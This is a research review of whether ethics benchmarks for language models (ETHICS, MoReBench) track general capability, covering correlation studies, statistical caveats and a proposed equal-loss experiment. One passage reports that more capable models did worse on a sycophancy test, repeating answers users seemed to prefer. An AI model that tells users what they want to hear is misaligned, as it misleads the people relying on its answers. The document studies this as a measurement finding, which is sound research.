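Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether benchmarks presented as tests of AI safety measure anything beyond general ability. They tested 27 base models and 26 chat models, with 0.5 to 180 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. These cover commonsense (PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, COPA), science, medicine and academic subjects (ARC, MedQA, MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K, MATH), logic and other hard reasoning (LogiQA, BBH), and predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA).

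The method turns twelve scores into one. Put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then finds the set of weights w along which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its weighted total:

capabilities score of model i = Σ_j B_ij w_j

The researchers then rank the models by this score and by a moral benchmark, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks, m is the number of models and there are no ties, this is

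ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (m(m² − 1))

Here is a small invented example with two general benchmarks, for which the weights are always equal (0.71 each) if the benchmarks correlate positively:

| Model | Reading | Maths | Capabilities score | Moral test | Rank on capabilities | Rank on moral test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.8 | 55 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 50 | 15 | −1.1 | 52 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 0.2 | 63 | 3 | 3 |
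| D | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 70 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 2.2 | 66 | 1 | 2 |

Four models differ by one rank, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Because ρ depends only on rank order, it would be the same if Model E were barely ahead of D in capability instead of far ahead.

One number per model summarises these benchmarks fairly well, capturing 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for five benchmarks and 19 models, so the share depends on which tests and models are included.

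### How closely ETHICS follows capability

| | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, all parts | 0.703 | 0.822 |
| Justice | 0.682 | 0.509 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.596 | 0.693 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.566 | 0.750 |
| Virtue | 0.559 | 0.735 |
| Deontology | 0.459 | 0.388 |

These are correlations with the capabilities score. For chat models, Ren and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.816 between ETHICS and training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They don't report this correlation for base models, but base models rank almost the same by compute as by capability (a correlation of 0.965), so the two can hardly be separated in those models.

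The paper uses the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, 0.675 for chat models, as a reference point. ETHICS scores correlate with capability more strongly than this average in both groups, and Ren and colleagues conclude that ETHICS largely measures general capability.

This baseline is too low, though, because it comes from correlating single benchmarks with each other, whereas the ETHICS figures correlate a benchmark with a composite of twelve, which is less noisy. If a thirteenth benchmark correlated at 0.675 with each of the twelve, it would correlate at about 0.81 with their equally weighted total. The chat figure of 0.822 is therefore what we would expect from an ordinary capability benchmark.

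The base models matter more here, and their result is less clear. Their larger shared component implies an average correlation of about 0.76 between benchmarks, so a typical thirteenth benchmark would correlate with the composite at about 0.86. ETHICS correlates at only 0.703, lower than any of the twelve benchmarks in the composite (the lowest is LAMBADA, at 0.728), although being part of the composite raises their correlations with it.

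This might mean that base models have some moral knowledge that varies separately from general ability. But a noisy test would produce the same result, and base models often give noisy answers. With 27 models, the 95% interval around 0.703 runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.85, and the real uncertainty is larger because eight of the models belong to one family, Qwen1.5. In both groups, each of the five parts correlates less with capability than the whole test does, which also suggests noise, because this would happen if every part measured much the same ability with its own errors.

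More capable models are better at recognizing moral norms, but this link to capability does not hold for behavior in general. On a test of sycophancy, where a model can repeat the answer the user seems to prefer, more capable models did worse (correlations of −0.656 for base models and −0.668 for chat models). Ren and colleagues tentatively separate tests of moral knowledge from tests of moral tendencies, but warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark.

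### Newer models and the effect of format

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated this kind of comparison with 56 benchmarks and 53 instruction-tuned models. They found that ethics benchmarks correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other.

They also went below total scores to single answers. In their statistical model, the chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

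P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted one statistical model with a single ability per language model and another with a separate ability for each benchmark. They tested which better predicted held-out answers. Separate abilities improved the AUC by only 0.012, both when pairing an ethics benchmark with a capability benchmark and when pairing two capability benchmarks. So a language model's general ability predicts its answers to ethics items nearly as well as an ability estimated from the ethics items.

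This agrees with the earlier result for chat models, but it rests on two ethics benchmarks, the hard version of ETHICS and the ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice. Desai and colleagues used the ambiguous dilemmas because current models score too similarly on the clear ones. There is no strong reason to expect scores on these dilemmas, which have no agreed verdicts, to correlate with scores on ETHICS, which tests agreed verdicts.

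Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted a high correlation between benchmarks better than a shared subject did (regression weights of 0.275 and 0.138). Like most capability benchmarks, ETHICS uses short answers that a program can check, so some of its correlation with them could come from skill at choosing and formatting answers.

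Desai and colleagues suggest removing the main component from every benchmark before comparing what is left. This would be an easy check to run on the base models in the 2024 study. If the five parts of ETHICS still correlated with one another after the removal, they would have something in common that the twelve general benchmarks don't measure. That could be moral knowledge or just the format of ETHICS, so researchers would also have to run the procedure on non-moral questions in the same format.

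### MoReBench and reasoning about dilemmas

The main contrary result comes from *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark that gives no credit for reaching a particular verdict. It has 1,000 scenarios, such as whether to force oneself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked with care. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how a model reasons about them. A criterion might require the model to mention a certain person's interests or explain how it weighs two duties. Each criterion has a weight of 1 to 3, with a minus sign if it describes something good reasoning should avoid.

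The published results cover 500 scenarios and 14 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, checks those steps against the criteria. Correlations between the benchmark's score and four common measures range from −0.245 to 0.216. The measures are user preference in Chatbot Arena, general questions in Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics in AIME 25 and programming in LiveCodeBench. The paper concludes that these measures do not predict moral reasoning.

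Size doesn't predict the regular score either. In each of the five families with several sizes, a small or middle-sized model scores highest. But smaller models often write longer reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. A second version of the score corrects for this by dividing the regular score by the average reasoning length in characters and multiplying by 1,000. On this version, the largest model comes first in four of the five families.

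Dividing by length is a severe correction. If one model scores 60 with 4,000 characters and another scores 50 with 2,000, their corrected scores are 15 and 25 per 1,000 characters, which puts the second model far ahead. The regular score favors long reasoning and the corrected score favors short reasoning, so neither shows how model size affects the quality of reasoning at a fixed length. Measuring that would require giving every model the same length limit.

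The low correlations are also less conclusive because all 14 models were strong by 2025 standards, and a narrow range of ability lowers a correlation. If their general ability varied only a third as much as that of the chat models in the 2024 study, a correlation of 0.82 would fall to about 0.43 even if the underlying relation were the same. With only 14 models, an observed correlation of 0.2 would then not be surprising, though −0.245 would be unusual.

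Correlations across a small number of models can be unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), two safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models and +0.02 across 18. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The reasoning text is another source of variation. The judge reads the actual intermediate steps for open models but usually a generated summary for closed models, because their developers hide the original. Some of the gap between model families may reflect how much detail the summaries keep.

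### Why both results can hold

ETHICS consists of cases on which people largely agree, and recognising one norm is usually enough to settle an item. In the example of the friend's meal, a model has to notice that the norms against lying and against hurting a friend both apply, and explain which matters more. It may know both norms and still reason poorly about the case. General ability could help nearly every model recognise ordinary norms, while models still differ widely in how they handle conflicts between them.

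The scores within *MoReBench* fit this explanation. On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about integrating different considerations. (The paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%, but the individual models' figures average to the higher numbers.) The comparison is imperfect because a model can avoid harmful advice by recommending very little.

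ETHICS and MoReBench also differ in format, not only in difficulty. ETHICS has short answers that a program can check, while MoReBench has long texts that a language model grades. Desai and colleagues found that this kind of difference can matter more than the subject of a test. Testing models on ETHICS items with the MoReBench method, and on MoReBench scenarios as multiple-choice questions, would separate the effect of the task from that of the format.

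*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* tested whether eight features of 13 models' written answers, including length and syntactic complexity, could predict each model's Kohlberg stage. None was a reliable predictor. But 13 data points provide very little information about eight predictors, and the complexity of an answer is a poor measure of how well a model understands language.

ETHICS is more relevant than MoReBench to knowledge gained in pretraining. The models tested on MoReBench all had extensive training after pretraining, some of it to produce long reasoning, and a base model could not easily take the test. The MoReBench results therefore weaken the claim that all moral competence follows general ability, but they hardly affect the narrower claim about recognising common norms.

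### When other language skills appear

General language competence develops on its own timeline during pretraining. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured two parts of it on checkpoints of Pythia and Olmo 3 7B.

To test morphology (the forms that words take), they compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation. For example, "books." should be more probable than "book." after "I love". The full stop matters because without it "book" could be the start of "book clubs". In Pythia, the probabilities start to change by about 100 million tokens in both the 70M and 12B parameter models. In the finished models, the correct forms are roughly 30 to 35 times as probable as the incorrect ones.

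The measure of meaning is the cosine similarity between a checkpoint's vector for a word and the final checkpoint's vector for the same word. In Pythia, this similarity begins its main rise well after 1 billion training tokens.

| What levels off | Model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for correct word forms | Pythia | 1 to 10 billion |
| Preference for correct word forms | Olmo 3 7B | 10 to 100 billion |
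| Similarity of words to their final representation | Pythia | after 100 billion |
| Similarity of words to their final representation | Olmo 3 7B | about 2 trillion |
| Moral probe on a held-out construction | OLMo-2 1B | about 19 billion |

In OLMo-2 1B, the moral probe had passed its word-only baseline by the time the model had trained on 4.2 billion tokens. If results from different models are comparable, probes can detect moral distinctions in context while models are still improving at word forms, and probe accuracy levels off at about the same time as word-form performance or somewhat later.

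Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe at every checkpoint, so the probe could detect a distinction even while the representation was changing. Similarity to the final checkpoint, however, stays below 1 until the representation stops changing, even if the model has long been able to use the word correctly. Comparing these two measures therefore doesn't show that models learn moral meaning before they learn what words mean.

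The measure may also depend on the length of the training run. The similarity levels off after about 100 billion of 300 billion tokens in Pythia, and after about 2 trillion of 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3. Both points are about a third of the way through training, but Olmo 3 has seen twenty times as much text by then. If the similarity showed when a model had learned word meanings, the two models should need more similar amounts of text. The plateau probably comes late partly because the measure compares each checkpoint with the end of the run, and partly because the learning rate falls during training.

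Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also tested whether models could find one word that links three others, such as "chair" for "rocking", "wheel" and "high". The models did poorly even at the end of training and often chose a word that commonly occurs near just one of the three, such as "rock". "Language competence" therefore covers skills that develop at very different times, so whether moral knowledge seems to appear early or late depends on which skill it is compared with.

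If moral scores and word-form scores rose together in the same model, moral knowledge might depend on grammar, but both increases could also result from something else, such as the learning-rate warm-up or the amount of text seen so far. Different timelines are more informative. A model that passed a well-controlled moral test before it could handle a certain grammatical form did not need that form to pass. If it passed the test later, it might have needed the form, or moral examples might just be rarer in its training text. The syntax and sentiment probes on OLMo-2 1B cannot distinguish between such explanations because the four sets of sentences differ in how easily the labels can be guessed from the words alone.

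### Why finished models cannot show the order

A correlation between moral and general language scores across finished models cannot show which ability the models learned first, because both scores are measured at the end of training. For example, if every model learned grammar in its first 5 billion tokens and moral norms between 20 and 50 billion, and larger models ended up better at both, the two scores would correlate strongly. The correlation would be exactly the same if the models learned norms before grammar but ended with the same scores.

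Moral and general scores could correlate strongly even if neither skill depends on the other, because more training text or better data could improve each separately. This limitation also applies to Takemoto's scaling law for Moral Machine dilemmas.

Checkpoints show the order in which abilities appear, but almost all abilities improve during pretraining. A moral score will therefore correlate with nearly any other score across the checkpoints of one run. To find out whether moral knowledge adds anything to general competence, researchers have to hold general competence constant while something else varies.

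### Comparing models at equal loss

Pretraining loss, the average penalty for poor predictions, offers a way to do this. On a text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens)

A small model late in training can have the same loss as a larger one early in training. Du and colleagues compared such models on other abilities, but nobody appears to have compared them on moral items. Pythia is the natural choice for this comparison because its models share the same training text and vocabulary, which makes their losses comparable across sizes.

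The test also needs non-moral items that are as hard as the moral ones. A moral pair might contrast hiding a letter to surprise a sister with hiding it to isolate her. A non-moral pair could contrast packing fish in ice to keep it fresh with packing it in ice to keep it warm. In both pairs, changing one word changes the label because of how that word combines with the rest of the sentence. Other pairs should make "warm" the sensible word and "surprise" the worse motive, so that no single word predicts the label. The two sets should also have similar word frequencies and word-only baselines. Reblitz-Richardson matched non-moral directions to moral ones by number of examples but not by difficulty, and measured the non-moral directions only in a finished model.

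A researcher would score both sets at many checkpoints of every size, then compare models wherever their losses agree. These results are invented:

| | 410M model, late | 1.4B model, early |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Non-moral items correct | 70% | 70% |
| Moral items correct, case 1 | 68% | 68% |
| Moral items correct, case 2 | 68% | 75% |

In case 1, the larger model has the same moral knowledge as the smaller one when both predict text equally well. If this held at every loss and for every pair of sizes, M = f(G) would be a good description, with loss as the measure of G. In case 2, the larger model does better on the moral items, and neither its loss nor its score on the non-moral items can explain the difference. If its non-moral score had also risen to 75%, size would help with something that loss doesn't measure, but not with morality in particular.

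Plotting both scores from the same data against loss for each model would show whether moral accuracy rises before, after, or at the same loss as accuracy on the controls. If it consistently rose later across model sizes, that would suggest that models learn moral knowledge later than the knowledge the controls test, provided the items are matched.

Equal loss is an imperfect control. Two models can have the same average loss while one is better at code and the other at stories, so the researcher should also match them on ordinary prose about people. The larger model also reaches a given loss earlier in training, when the learning rate is higher, and the bigger weight updates can temporarily raise its loss. The non-moral items help because such effects should change both the moral and non-moral scores.

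The test would also need many more items than the existing moral sets for OLMo-2 1B. With 1,000 items of each kind, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and a comparison of four such scores has a standard error of about 3 points. A moral advantage of 7 points would probably stand out, but one of 3 points would not. The researcher could repeat the whole comparison with Pythia's second training run at each size.
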